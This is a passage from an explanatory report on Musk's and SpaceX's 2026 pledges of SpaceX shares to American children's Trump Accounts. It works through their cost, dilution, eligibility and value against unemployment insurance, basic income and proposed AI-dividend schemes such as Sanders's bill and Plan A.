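| Numerama (Imperatrice) | France | Own article | Possible step toward universal income (Anthropic's fund) |
| 01net (Olcina) | France | Own article | Redistribution of wealth from AI |
| Atlantico | France | Own column | Philanthropy or publicity |
| Begeek | France | Own article | Political move in a crisis of trust (Anthropic's fund) |
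| Open (Pillai) | India | Own column | Reputation management |
| Mathrubhumi | India | Own article | Response to AI's effects on society |
| Deccan Chronicle | India | Bloomberg | A donation worth $10.5 billion |
| New Indian Express | India | AP and AFP | A pledge following Anthropic's; giving on Carnegie's scale |
| Hindustan Times | India | Probably agency copy | Rival approaches to philanthropy |
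| Semafor (Rao) | United States | Own article | Attempt to win over a skeptical public |
| Marketplace | United States | Own report | Possible tax saving, doubtful public benefit |

Diamandis, an American, discussed universal high income at length, while Serraf and Pillai wrote about philanthropy and image, so these articles don't show a sharp divide between foreign writers who saw universal income and Americans who saw charity. The National, from the United Arab Emirates, also put public hostility to AI in the headline of *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), which its US bureau wrote. American reporting did go further into tax and company law, perhaps because the donors, the children and the tax authority are all American.

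## The enlarged pledge of November and the first transfers

On November 25, 2026, the day before Thanksgiving, SpaceX joined Musk's pledge. The company committed to give one newly issued Class A share to every "currently active" Trump Account, and said Musk would match the number of shares it gave (SpaceX, 2026). In a broader statement on X that day, Musk wrote that every child in America would receive two shares, one from the company and one from him (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*).

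The October pledge had no eligibility rules or schedule, but President Trump said that day that the shares would go through Trump Accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Musk's 2027 SpaceX Share Gift Will Use Trump Accounts* (2026). The November terms confirmed this.

SpaceX stock closed at $127.44 on November 25, so two shares were worth about $255. *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share* (Lin, 2026) values the gift at nearly $18 billion if all of the nearly 70 million accounts qualify. Berkowitz multiplied by 72 million minors instead and got $18.35 billion. The second estimate is about $500 million higher because it includes about 2 million children who have no account and would not receive a gift made to accounts.

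The share price had fallen about 13% since October in a wider sell-off of AI-linked stocks. Each child was now due two shares instead of one, but the two were worth only 75% more than the single share had been in October.

### Who pays for the second share

Musk himself still promised one share per child. The second share comes from SpaceX, so all of the company's owners pay for it. Some coverage, including CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* (2026), nevertheless described the announcement as Musk doubling his commitment.

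SpaceX will create the new shares, so its half of the gift costs it no cash. According to Lin, the company had about 13.58 billion shares in mid-October. The dilution is therefore:

70 million ÷ 13.58 billion = about 0.5%

Someone who owned 1% of SpaceX before the gift would own about 0.995% afterward. An investor with $10,000 of stock at the November 25 price would give up about $51. Berkowitz expected little effect on investors, and the 13% fall in the share price since October had already cost them far more.

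Lin puts Musk's stake at roughly 45%, so Musk bears close to half the cost of the company's gift and all the cost of his own.

| Who bears the cost | Company's share | Musk's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | $4.0 billion | $8.9 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Other SpaceX shareholders | $4.9 billion | None | $4.9 billion |
| Total | $8.9 billion | $8.9 billion | $17.8 billion |

Before any tax savings, Musk would give up about a fifth more than the $10.66 billion his October promise was worth when he made it. The total could be somewhat lower, because the 4.8 billion shares that Burleigh reported in October would be only about 35% of the company. The two counts may differ because they treat stock options or unvested shares differently. With a 35% stake, Musk would bear just over $3 billion of the company's half.

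The gift barely affects Musk's control. Class A shares carry one vote each, while the 5.33 billion Class B shares carry 10. The new shares would add about 0.1% to the total votes, and his share of the vote would fall from 82% to 81.9%. The other shareholders could not have outvoted him if they had objected to paying $4.9 billion.

The company's half dilutes existing owners, which makes it closer to Sam Altman's proposed fund than the October pledge was. But SpaceX is giving only once, the amount is about a fifth of the 2.5% Altman proposed for each year, and its controlling shareholder decided to give it.

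### December and June

Musk said on X that SpaceX would transfer its shares in December and that he would give his own in June 2027. He can't do so earlier because his stock is locked up for 366 days after the June 2026 listing. A separate 180-day lockup was due to end on December 8, according to The News International's *Elon Musk promises free SpaceX shares for children through Trump Accounts* (2026).

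Two days before that date, Musk wrote that he hoped the company's first shares would go out "within a week or so." CBS News' *SpaceX shares could reach kids' Trump Accounts in about a week* (2026) opened with the firmer claim that the shares "will hit" the accounts in that time. On December 8, Tronco still described the transfers as something the company hoped to begin, so apparently no child had yet received a share from SpaceX or Musk. SpaceX had warned investors that its plans depended on "third-party and government approvals."

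The Shotwells' first gifts are also due in December, so a 12-year-old in a lower-income area could own two SpaceX shares six months before Musk gives any.

The six-month gap matters most to teenagers who turn 18 in 2027, whose accounts leave the growth period at the end of 2026. If the company's share arrives before then, they can sell it in January, but Musk's may come too late for them to receive through the program. A baby born in early 2027 would be too late for the company's share but might receive Musk's.

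### Which accounts are active

SpaceX has not said whether unclaimed accounts qualify or how many accounts it considers active. "Active" could mean that an account exists, that it holds money, or that a parent has claimed it. According to White House figures that Tronco reports, more than 27 million of the nearly 70 million accounts held money on December 1.

The number of claimed accounts is harder to estimate. Families had signed up fewer than 10 million children themselves, and parents have since claimed several million of the accounts that Treasury opened automatically. If both groups count as claimed, the total is probably between 10 and 15 million. The table uses 12 million.

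| Meaning of "active" | Accounts | Company's gift | With Musk's match | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 70 million | $8.9 billion | $17.8 billion | 0.5% |
| Holds money | 27 million | $3.4 billion | $6.9 billion | 0.2% |
| Claimed by a parent | About 12 million | $1.5 billion | $3.1 billion | 0.1% |

Some evidence suggests that only claimed accounts will qualify. Musk followed his December 6 remark about the first shares with "Be sure to claim your child's account!" EconoTimes' *Eligible Families Must File Separately to Request $1,000 for Trump Accounts* (2026) describes parents having to "claim and activate" an automatic account, which implies that an unclaimed one isn't active.

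On the other hand, charitable gifts already go into unclaimed accounts. FitzGerald (2026), in *Does Your Child Have A Share Of The $6 Billion Sitting Unclaimed*, reports that donors have put billions of dollars in children's names before the parents did anything. The September regulations let donors choose children by birth year and place, and if those are the only criteria allowed, SpaceX could not leave out unclaimed accounts. Musk also keeps referring to every child. All this makes the broad meaning somewhat more likely, though SpaceX could easily have written "every Trump Account" if it meant that.

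If SpaceX gives 12 million shares and Musk only matches that number, he will give about a sixth of what he promised in October. He would have to give more than SpaceX to keep his promise to the other 60 million children. Many of them are from poorer families, who were less likely to sign up before enrollment became automatic.

### The rush to claim accounts

According to *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids* (Tiarsmith, 2026), parents claimed fewer than 1% of the 60 million automatic accounts in the first week, which works out to fewer than 90,000 a day.

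Parents claimed accounts much faster after the November pledge. On December 1, the White House said they had claimed nearly 1 million in five days, or about 200,000 a day. On December 6, the investor Brad Gerstner said 3 million had been claimed in the previous seven days, or about 430,000 a day. These periods probably overlap, so the totals can't be added. Gerstner is also one of the program's main promoters, and his figure came from a post on X. But a CNBC report also indicates an increase, with about 1 million activations over the Thanksgiving weekend, the most for any weekend so far, according to *Musk Says First Free SpaceX Shares Could Reach Children's Trump Accounts* (Faisal, 2026).

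The pledge is the most likely cause, though the government was also promoting the accounts that week. On November 24, Treasury announced that friends and family had contributed more than $1 billion to the accounts and that Trump had personally donated, according to Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026). Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, a critic of Trump, also urged parents to consider the accounts despite their political disagreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Critic Jared Polis Urges Parents To Put Politics Aside* (2026).

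At 3 million a week, parents would claim nearly all the remaining accounts by about April. The pace will probably slow, since the most interested families tend to act first.

For families with a baby, claiming the account could also lead to the federal $1,000, nearly eight times the price of one SpaceX share in November. Parents have to request that money separately, so a parent who downloads the app for the share could still miss the larger payment. But if the pledge leads even a few hundred thousand more families to request the $1,000, hundreds of millions of dollars of public money will go to children who might not have received it.

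### A share every year

On Thanksgiving Day, Musk promised to give each American child one more SpaceX share every year. Neither he nor the company has explained how this would work. Leclerc (2026), in *Elon Musk promet deux actions SpaceX à chaque enfant américain*, asked why Musk would promise an annual gift without giving its terms.

Musk could afford the pledge for a long time. Each year's 70 million shares would be worth about $8.9 billion at the November price and make up about 1.5% of the 4.8 billion shares that Burleigh reported he held. Over 18 years, he would give away about 1.26 billion shares, roughly a quarter of that holding. A child who received one share every year from birth to 17 would collect 18 shares, worth about $2,300 at the November price. A 16-year-old in 2026 would get only a few before aging out.

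The new promise changes the argument about whether the pledge is a step toward universal income. In October, nobody had offered a regular source of money for the accounts. Now Musk has, and a yearly payment to every child looks much more like a citizen's dividend than a single share does.

The gift would work more like a capital grant paid in installments than a citizen's dividend, which people can spend when it arrives. Under the account rules, a child generally can't withdraw anything until around the age of 18, which is also when Musk's gifts would stop, so almost nobody could spend the money while still receiving the payments.

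Its legal basis is also much weaker. Alaska's legislature can cut the state's dividend, but it must vote on the amount. Musk could end his by not making the next transfer, and a post on X would not normally bind his heirs. SpaceX's commitment covers one share per active account and includes no provision for later years.

### Jacquet's case for owning capital

The yearly promise also fits an argument that the French entrepreneur Denis Jacquet made two days later, on November 28, in the Atlantico article *Elon Musk double sa promesse de dons d’actions Space X* (Jacquet, 2026). Jacquet rejects the idea that the gift is a billionaire's whim. He thinks Musk has worried for years about what AI will do to jobs and wants the next generation to own capital before much of today's work disappears.

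Jacquet argues that if AI destroys many jobs, capital will have to supplement people's income from work, and he does not think a basic income can do this. Cash can top up wages, as the payments in the American trials did, so his claim makes more sense as a point about ownership. When profits grow faster than wages, shareholders gain automatically, while people on a basic income have to wait for legislators to raise it.

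Alaska's fund owns capital and pays residents cash from it, so the choice is less stark than he suggests. A SpaceX share locked in a child's account, however, adds nothing to the household's income.

Jacquet does not expect share gifts to make people equal. He calls them a source of hope and a temporary measure until society moves to a different model, and he imagines each generation receiving a few percent of capital. The two shares per child total about 1% of SpaceX. Eighteen years of annual gifts would add about 9% of the company's current shares, a substantial stake in SpaceX but a very small part of American business.

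He would also prefer to distribute a diversified basket of shares to limit the risk. The accounts held a little over $9 billion at the start of December, mostly in index funds. If all 70 million qualify, the company's gift alone would make SpaceX stock about half of the program's assets, and Musk's match would raise that to about two-thirds. About 43 million accounts held no money, so SpaceX would be their only investment. By November 25, the stock had fallen about 44% from its June peak.

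SpaceX could instead sell the same 70 million new shares to investors and put the $8.9 billion into index funds in the children's accounts. Its owners would not give up much more, because the dilution would be the same, although selling so many shares might push the price down a little. The gift would lose some of the appeal for Musk of making every child a part-owner of his company. But Jacquet argues that children need capital because AI may take away their future wages, and nobody knows yet which companies will end up with the profits.

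## Whether share gifts can do the work of state welfare

Suppose an office administrator with two children, aged 11 and 8, loses her job to software in July 2027. If SpaceX and Musk have both kept to their timetable, each child owns two shares by then. At the November 25 price of $127.44, the four shares would be worth about $510.

State unemployment insurance paid an average of $492.33 a week in the year to July 2026, and the average claimant drew it for 15.88 weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. That comes to about $7,800, or fifteen times the value of the shares, and a claimant would have received more than the shares are worth by early in the second week.

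She also couldn't use the $510 to pay the rent due in August 2027. The money belongs to the children, and under the account rules it becomes available in January 2034 for the older child and January 2037 for the younger. The family could sell SpaceX's two shares in December 2031 and Musk's in June 2032, but the cash would have to stay in the accounts.

Unemployment benefits vary widely between states. In early 2026, the maximum weekly payment was $235 in Mississippi and $1,152 in Washington state, according to NELP, a workers' rights group. Even in Mississippi, a little over two weeks of the maximum payment is worth more than the four shares. North Carolina and Tennessee stop paying after 12 weeks when unemployment is low, according to CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*. Nationally, about 36% of claimants use up their benefits. If the administrator uses up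 hers before finding work, she can't sell her four shares to replace the income.

### Six points of comparison

A gift of shares could replace a welfare payment only if it matched the payment in at least six respects: amount, timing, coverage, risk, legal right and permanence. The table compares the shares with unemployment insurance and a basic income of $1,000 a month, which no American government pays.

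| | Two SpaceX shares per child | Unemployment insurance | Basic income of $1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | About $255, once | $492 a week on average | $12,000 a year |
| Timing | Around age 18 | Weekly, soon after a job loss | Monthly |
| Coverage | Children with a qualifying account | Workers with enough recent earnings | Every adult |
| Risk | One company's share price | Fixed in dollars | Fixed in dollars |
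| Legal right | None until the share arrives | Yes | Yes, once legislators pass it |
| Permanence | A promise of one more share a year | The program is permanent, but each claim runs out | Until legislators repeal it |

The main weakness of unemployment insurance is its coverage. States received about 1.87 million claims in a typical week of July 2026, while roughly 7 million Americans were out of work. Many of those not claiming had used up their benefits, had quit their jobs, had never applied or had not earned enough to qualify. The shares do nothing to close this gap for graduates or workers without children.

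The legal position is more mixed than the table shows. Federal law sets the broad requirements for unemployment benefits and the states write the details, which produces 53 separate programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation*. A worker who meets her state's conditions has a legal right to payment. SpaceX, by contrast, labeled parts of its November announcement as forward-looking statements, a category that gives companies some protection from investor lawsuits when plans change. But once a share reaches a child's account, it belongs to the child, and taking it back would be harder than it is for a state legislature to cut next year's unemployment benefit.

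A child could also keep a share for life, while a benefit claim ends after a few months. But the share would help with regular bills only if SpaceX paid a dividend. If the company paid out 4% of its value each year, the administrator's children would receive about $20 a year in total.

### The national sums

Giving one share to each of 70 million children would cost $8.9 billion at the November price. Sending $1,000 a month to 270 million adults would cost $3.24 trillion a year, or $8.9 billion a day, so Musk's promised annual gift would pay for one day of that basic income.

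| | Value | Days of basic income |
|---|---|---|
| One share per child | $8.9 billion | 1 |
| Two shares per child | $17.8 billion | 2 |
| State unemployment benefits in 2025 | $34.4 billion | 4 |
| Musk's whole SpaceX stake | $779 billion | 88 |
| All of SpaceX | $1.73 trillion | 195 |

Lin puts Musk's stake at 45%, or about 6.1 billion shares. Divided among 340 million US residents, that would be worth roughly $2,300 each. Burleigh's figure of 4.8 billion shares would give each resident $1,800. Neither amount is realistic, because selling that much stock at once would push the price down sharply. Either way, the largest fortune in the world would fund a basic income for less than three months.

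A permanent fund would avoid spending the capital, but it would have to be enormous. At a payout of 4% a year:

$3.24 trillion ÷ 0.04 = $81 trillion

This is about 47 times the value of SpaceX and probably more than the combined value of all listed American companies. It comes to $300,000 per adult, or around 2,350 SpaceX shares each.

The gift looks much more substantial when compared with unemployment insurance. One share per child costs $8.9 billion, about a quarter of what the states paid in regular unemployment benefits in 2025, and two shares per child cost just over half. But the states paid 5.3 million people an average of about $6,500 each, while the one-share gift gives 70 million children $127 each.

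The same $8.9 billion would pay for 18 million weeks of unemployment benefits at the average rate, or about nine extra weeks for everyone who exhausted their benefits in a year. McKinsey forecasts that 11 million workers may have to change occupations over a decade. Paying all of them benefits for an average spell would cost $86 billion, slightly less than ten years of one share per child. Musk has promised enough to make a real difference to people who lose their jobs, but almost none of it will go to them.

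Unemployment insurance also grows when more people need it. If claims double, spending roughly doubles without a new law. In the long slump after the 2008 crash, it exceeded $100 billion a year. The number of shares in the gift depends on the number of children, which does not change when their parents lose their jobs.

### Six weeks of price risk

SpaceX closed at $146.03 on the last trading day before Musk's first pledge and at $127.44 on November 25, less than six weeks later. The administrator's four shares would have lost $74, or 12.7% of their value. State officials would have had to explain a cut of the same percentage to the average unemployment benefit, from $492 to $430 a week.

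The decline in SpaceX's share price is larger over a longer period. A share was worth $165 on July 6, when Gwynne Shotwell announced a gift of stock. Hoffman (2026) valued the gift at $320 million in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*. By late November, the same shares were worth about $250 million.

A fall in the share price one autumn may not matter to a child who can't sell for years, and the price could recover long before 2034, but an unemployed parent can't wait that long for money. If the accounts allowed emergency withdrawals, many families would sell in a recession, when share prices are usually low.

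SpaceX shares fell along with other AI stocks. If investors decide that AI will earn less than they had hoped, technology companies may cut jobs while their shares are falling, and a family could lose a wage and part of its savings in the same month. An unemployment benefit wouldn't shrink with those savings, because its amount doesn't depend on share prices.

### The case for ownership

Supporters of wider ownership mostly worry about the opposite outcome, in which AI succeeds and shares gain value as wages fall. At the July launch ceremony for the accounts, one speaker said that 38% of American families had no exposure to the stock market, according to the White House's *President Trump Rings in Trump Accounts with Historic Opening Bell Ceremony* (2026). Those families would have no stock gains to offset lower wages. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, from the Washington think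 tank CSIS, argues that the 401(k) retirement plan gave many American workers a way to turn wages into wealth, and that the country may need another way to build wealth if wages matter less.

The argument is sound, but the shares are far too few to offer much protection. Suppose AI reduces a worker's pay by $10,000 a year and SpaceX's share price rises tenfold. The family's four shares would be worth $5,100, about half of one year's loss. To replace $10,000 every year with a 4% payout, the family would need $250,000 of stock after the rise, or nearly 200 shares.

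Even if the AI industry succeeds, SpaceX's share price might not rise much, because the investors who valued the company at $1.73 trillion in November already expected a good deal of success. The price would rise a lot only if SpaceX did better than they expected.

Gifts also need no new tax, an important advantage because the state depends heavily on taxing work. Payroll taxes on employers pay for unemployment benefits, so a large fall in employment would cut the program's income while claims rose. States already owed the federal government $2.6 billion in loans for their unemployment programs in the summer of 2026, when few people were claiming. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* warns that if cheap AI lowered prices across the economy, federal revenue could fall even if output stayed the same.

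Another advantage of share gifts is that they can start quickly, though a donor can also stop them just as quickly. SpaceX hoped to deliver its first shares within two months of Musk's first pledge, while Congress has yet to pass any law sharing AI profits with the public.

Compounding makes the case for ownership stronger. If Musk gave a newborn one share every year through age 17 and the price rose 7% a year after inflation, the 18 shares would be worth about $7,750 in today's money on the child's eighteenth birthday. That would be a useful start in life, though the child would owe tax on most of it. An average spell of unemployment benefits pays almost exactly the same amount in less than four months.

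Few backers of ownership say that shares should replace welfare. In its November statement, SpaceX described the gift in terms of long-term savings and ownership. Musk himself recommends federal checks for people who lose their jobs. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework, which Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* summarizes, assigns each tool to a different level of unemployment:

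- At about 5%, roughly the current situation, the government would set up capital accounts for everyone, along with wage insurance and training grants.
- At about 10%, as in a severe recession, it would add longer and more uniform unemployment benefits.
- Above any historical peak, it would move toward a universal basic income and raise more of its revenue from consumption, capital gains and AI use.

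Unlike Trump Accounts, Anthropic's accounts would be open to workers in jobs exposed to AI, allow withdrawals during a career change, and include shares in AI companies. Such an account could partly replace a benefit if someone had put enough money in it beforehand. Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that studies how to share AI's economic gains, pointed out that Anthropic had not promised the public any of its own stock. It thought that doing so at a public listing would help show whether the framework was more than talk. In October, Anthropic committed shares, but to a fund it owns.

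The research group Epoch AI argues that a public fund and individually owned capital both give citizens more control than a basic income does, because shareholders can influence what companies do. It notes, though, that the shares may carry no votes. The shares in the SpaceX gift do carry votes, but two for every child would amount to only about 0.2% of the total.

### Gifts and support for taxes

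Share gifts might make voters less willing to tax AI companies. Politicians could argue that the donors are already doing their part, and millions of parents would have a reason to dislike anything that lowered SpaceX's share price.

The shares give parents little financial reason to oppose a new tax. If a tax reduced the share price by 10%, the administrator's family would lose $51, but they would still come out ahead if it paid for even a $100 check to each of the family's three members. Any larger effect would require parents to start thinking of themselves as investors.

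There is some evidence that owning shares can change people's political views. In an experiment published in 2021, Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo gave people in England money to invest over several weeks. Those who invested in shares moved to the right in their views on personal responsibility, equality and economic policy. But they were making regular decisions about real money, and a parent who checks a locked account twice a year might not change their views at all.

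Alaska's history is harder to interpret. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, two years before it paid the first dividend, and has not brought the tax back. Oil money made both possible, so the dividend did not cause the tax cut. But any American AI fund would probably face the same conflict as Alaska between larger checks and other public spending.

Gifts could also make public ownership seem more normal, but prominent people in both parties already favored a public stake several months before Musk's pledge. Vice President JD Vance said President Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies and preferred this to cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware.

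In *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, Saunders thinks the consensus on an AI dividend will break down once anyone has to choose between cash, stock and jobs. He notes that investors in the AI labs are funding political groups that oppose all three. An executive could sincerely give away shares while the company's investors pay for campaigns against a tax. The pledge is too recent for there to be good evidence of its effect on voters, and parents will not know for some time whether the shares are worth much.

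### Public funds and taxes paid in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, whose text was released on June 18, 2026, would give the public a 50% stake in AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales through a one-time tax paid in shares (Roll Call, 2026). A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public's interest in the companies. The yearly payment of about $1,000 per person would depend on the companies paying a 5% dividend (Fortune, 2026).

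A 5% annual payout is doubtful. To pay that on the government's $7 trillion half, the companies would have to pay the same on the private half, or about $700 billion a year in total. Large technology companies usually pay out less than 1% of their value a year, and many AI companies still spend more than they earn. The fund would probably have to sell some shares each year or pay much less than $1,000 at first.

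*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Sanders's office, adds that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would still shrink, and so would everyone's payment. The fund would carry the same kind of risk as a child's SpaceX share, although spread over many companies.

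Critics quoted by The Center Square, an American news service, said the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. A one-time tax gives a company no reason to leave after it has paid, but companies could move before the tax took effect, or founders could start new ones elsewhere because they expected Congress to repeat the tax. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

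Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was then running for Congress, proposed a less drastic plan in April. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that it would fund direct payments, training and government oversight of AI. According to Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast*, the funding would start only once the economy crossed certain thresholds. One source would be a tax on tokens, the small units of text in which companies measure and sell AI use. Another would be warrants, which would let the government buy AI companies' shares later at a preset price.

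Suppose a share costs $100 and the government holds a warrant to buy it at $300. If the price rises to $250, the warrant is worth nothing. If it reaches $500, the government can buy at $300 and gain $200 per share. The companies give up almost nothing unless they become extraordinarily successful, and by then the public may badly need the money. A warrant is therefore closer to insurance than an ordinary share is. It would pay nothing if AI destroyed jobs without making these companies rich, but the token tax would help in that case.

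Much would depend on the thresholds. Windfall Trust notes that hiring and workforce participation may be better measures of AI's effects than the unemployment rate, because many of those affected would never enter the workforce or would drop out of it. In November 2026, for example, unemployment fell even though employers cut jobs.

OpenAI wants companies and the state to share the task of providing welfare. *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (Cabili, 2026) describes an April document in which the company also suggests trials of a four-day week and giving every American an ownership interest in AI's gains. OpenAI has reportedly offered the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company. Anthropic put the same fraction into its own fund, but elected officials would control OpenAI's stake.

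The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would start with consumption taxes, which they argue could become the government's main source of revenue if AI displaces human labor, because people would still spend money even if few earned wages. Later, AI systems might use a growing share of the economy's resources themselves, and a tax on human spending would no longer raise enough. The government would then have to tax the AI systems directly.

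They compare this second problem to harvesting a resource that grows. If AI capital grows by 20% a year, taking $100 now means having about $249 less in five years. A patient society would take little at first, but one with millions of unemployed people would want more right away, even if that meant a smaller economy later. A donor who gives children locked shares has in effect chosen the patient option for them.

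### A citizen's dividend of $1 million

The largest proposal of 2026 comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In July, it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and check each other's data centers. The nonprofit's *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the plan would pay every American adult a citizen's dividend, starting at $45,000 a year in 2032 and reaching $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040.

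Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, instead puts the dividend at $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. It says the dividend rises with the production of computing power, and that the figures are adjusted for extreme deflation because robots and AI would make most goods much cheaper. In both accounts, the payment would quickly exceed any existing welfare benefit.

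Governments would raise the money by limiting total computing power and the number of robots, and charging companies for permits to use them. If an AI worker earned a company $50,000 a year after electricity and other costs, and companies wanted more permits than were available, they would bid the price of a permit up toward $50,000. Most of the profit from replacing workers would then go to the state, which would pass most of it on to citizens.

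Paying 270 million adults $1 million each a year would take $270 trillion, about eight times current American output. The scenario limits growth to one doubling of the economy a year, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The $33 trillion economy would need just over three doublings to produce $270 trillion, or just over four if the dividend took half of output. The first payment, in 2032, would require over a third of current output.

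The dividend in Plan A is affordable only if the economy grows far faster than any country's ever has. The scenario also assumes that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Plan A puts the chance of something like this happening at 5% to 20%.

According to Windfall Trust, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts both the plan's assumption of 50% growth in 2032 and the idea that permit fees alone could pay for so much welfare. Krier also thinks the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error, but *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says this misreads the plan. If the agreement with China broke down and countries abandoned their limits on computing power, permits would lose much of their value, and people without jobs would lose their dividend income.

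The short-seller James Chanos joked that the dividend would arrive at about the time SpaceX was worth more than the whole world's annual output. Musk has said that SpaceX will be worth more than the rest of Earth if it achieves its goals. If SpaceX were worth as much as the world's annual output, about $120 trillion, one share would cost around $8,800 and the administrator's children would own about $35,000 of stock between them, up from $510. That is still less than the dividend their mother alone would receive in the first year of Plan A.

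| Plan | Source of the money | Yearly payment | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's annual gift | His own shares | One share, about $127 | American children |
| Sanders's bill | Half the stock of large AI companies | About $1,000 | Every American |
| Bores's AI dividend | Token tax, warrants and other tax changes | Not fixed | Americans, once the economy crosses the thresholds |
| Plan A | Fees for computing power and robots | $45,000, rising to $1 million by 2035 | American adults, with much smaller payments abroad |

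### People outside the gifts

Most of these plans are limited to the United States, although American AI is sold almost everywhere. A software tester in Bengaluru or an accounts clerk in Lyon could lose a job to the same product as the administrator. Their children cannot have a Trump Account without a US Social Security number, and only American legislators decide whether to tax SpaceX's shareholders.

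The clerk in Lyon loses little by missing the gift. French unemployment insurance typically pays somewhat more than half of a worker's former gross wage for up to 18 months, which is more generous than in most American states. But France funds this largely through taxes and contributions from French workers and employers. If the jobs disappeared and the profits went to companies in California and Texas, France would have more people to support and less money to support them.

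The tester in Bengaluru is in a much weaker position. India has no general unemployment insurance. Its scheme for some insured workers pays benefits for only about three months and excludes many better-paid software staff. Their work is also the kind that foreign customers could most easily hand to AI, since those customers already buy it over the internet.

Anthropic has not said which "specific populations" its fund might pay, so it could help people abroad. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* argues that national tax reforms and basic income pilots can't solve a worldwide problem, and calls for a global dividend system. Under Plan A's version, the American government would start by paying an average of $1,200 a year to about 4 billion adults in other countries, excluding China, which would have its own AI boom. That would be several months' income for many Indians and about two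 weeks of a typical wage in France. By 2035, the payment abroad would reach $10,000, or 1% of what each American adult received.

France and India could raise some money without American help by taxing AI where customers use it, as they already tax other purchases. Such a token tax would apply to an American company's sales in Lyon even if all its profits and shareholders were in the United States. The tax would also make AI more expensive for French and Indian firms that compete with American ones, and India especially might hesitate to raise costs for its software exporters.
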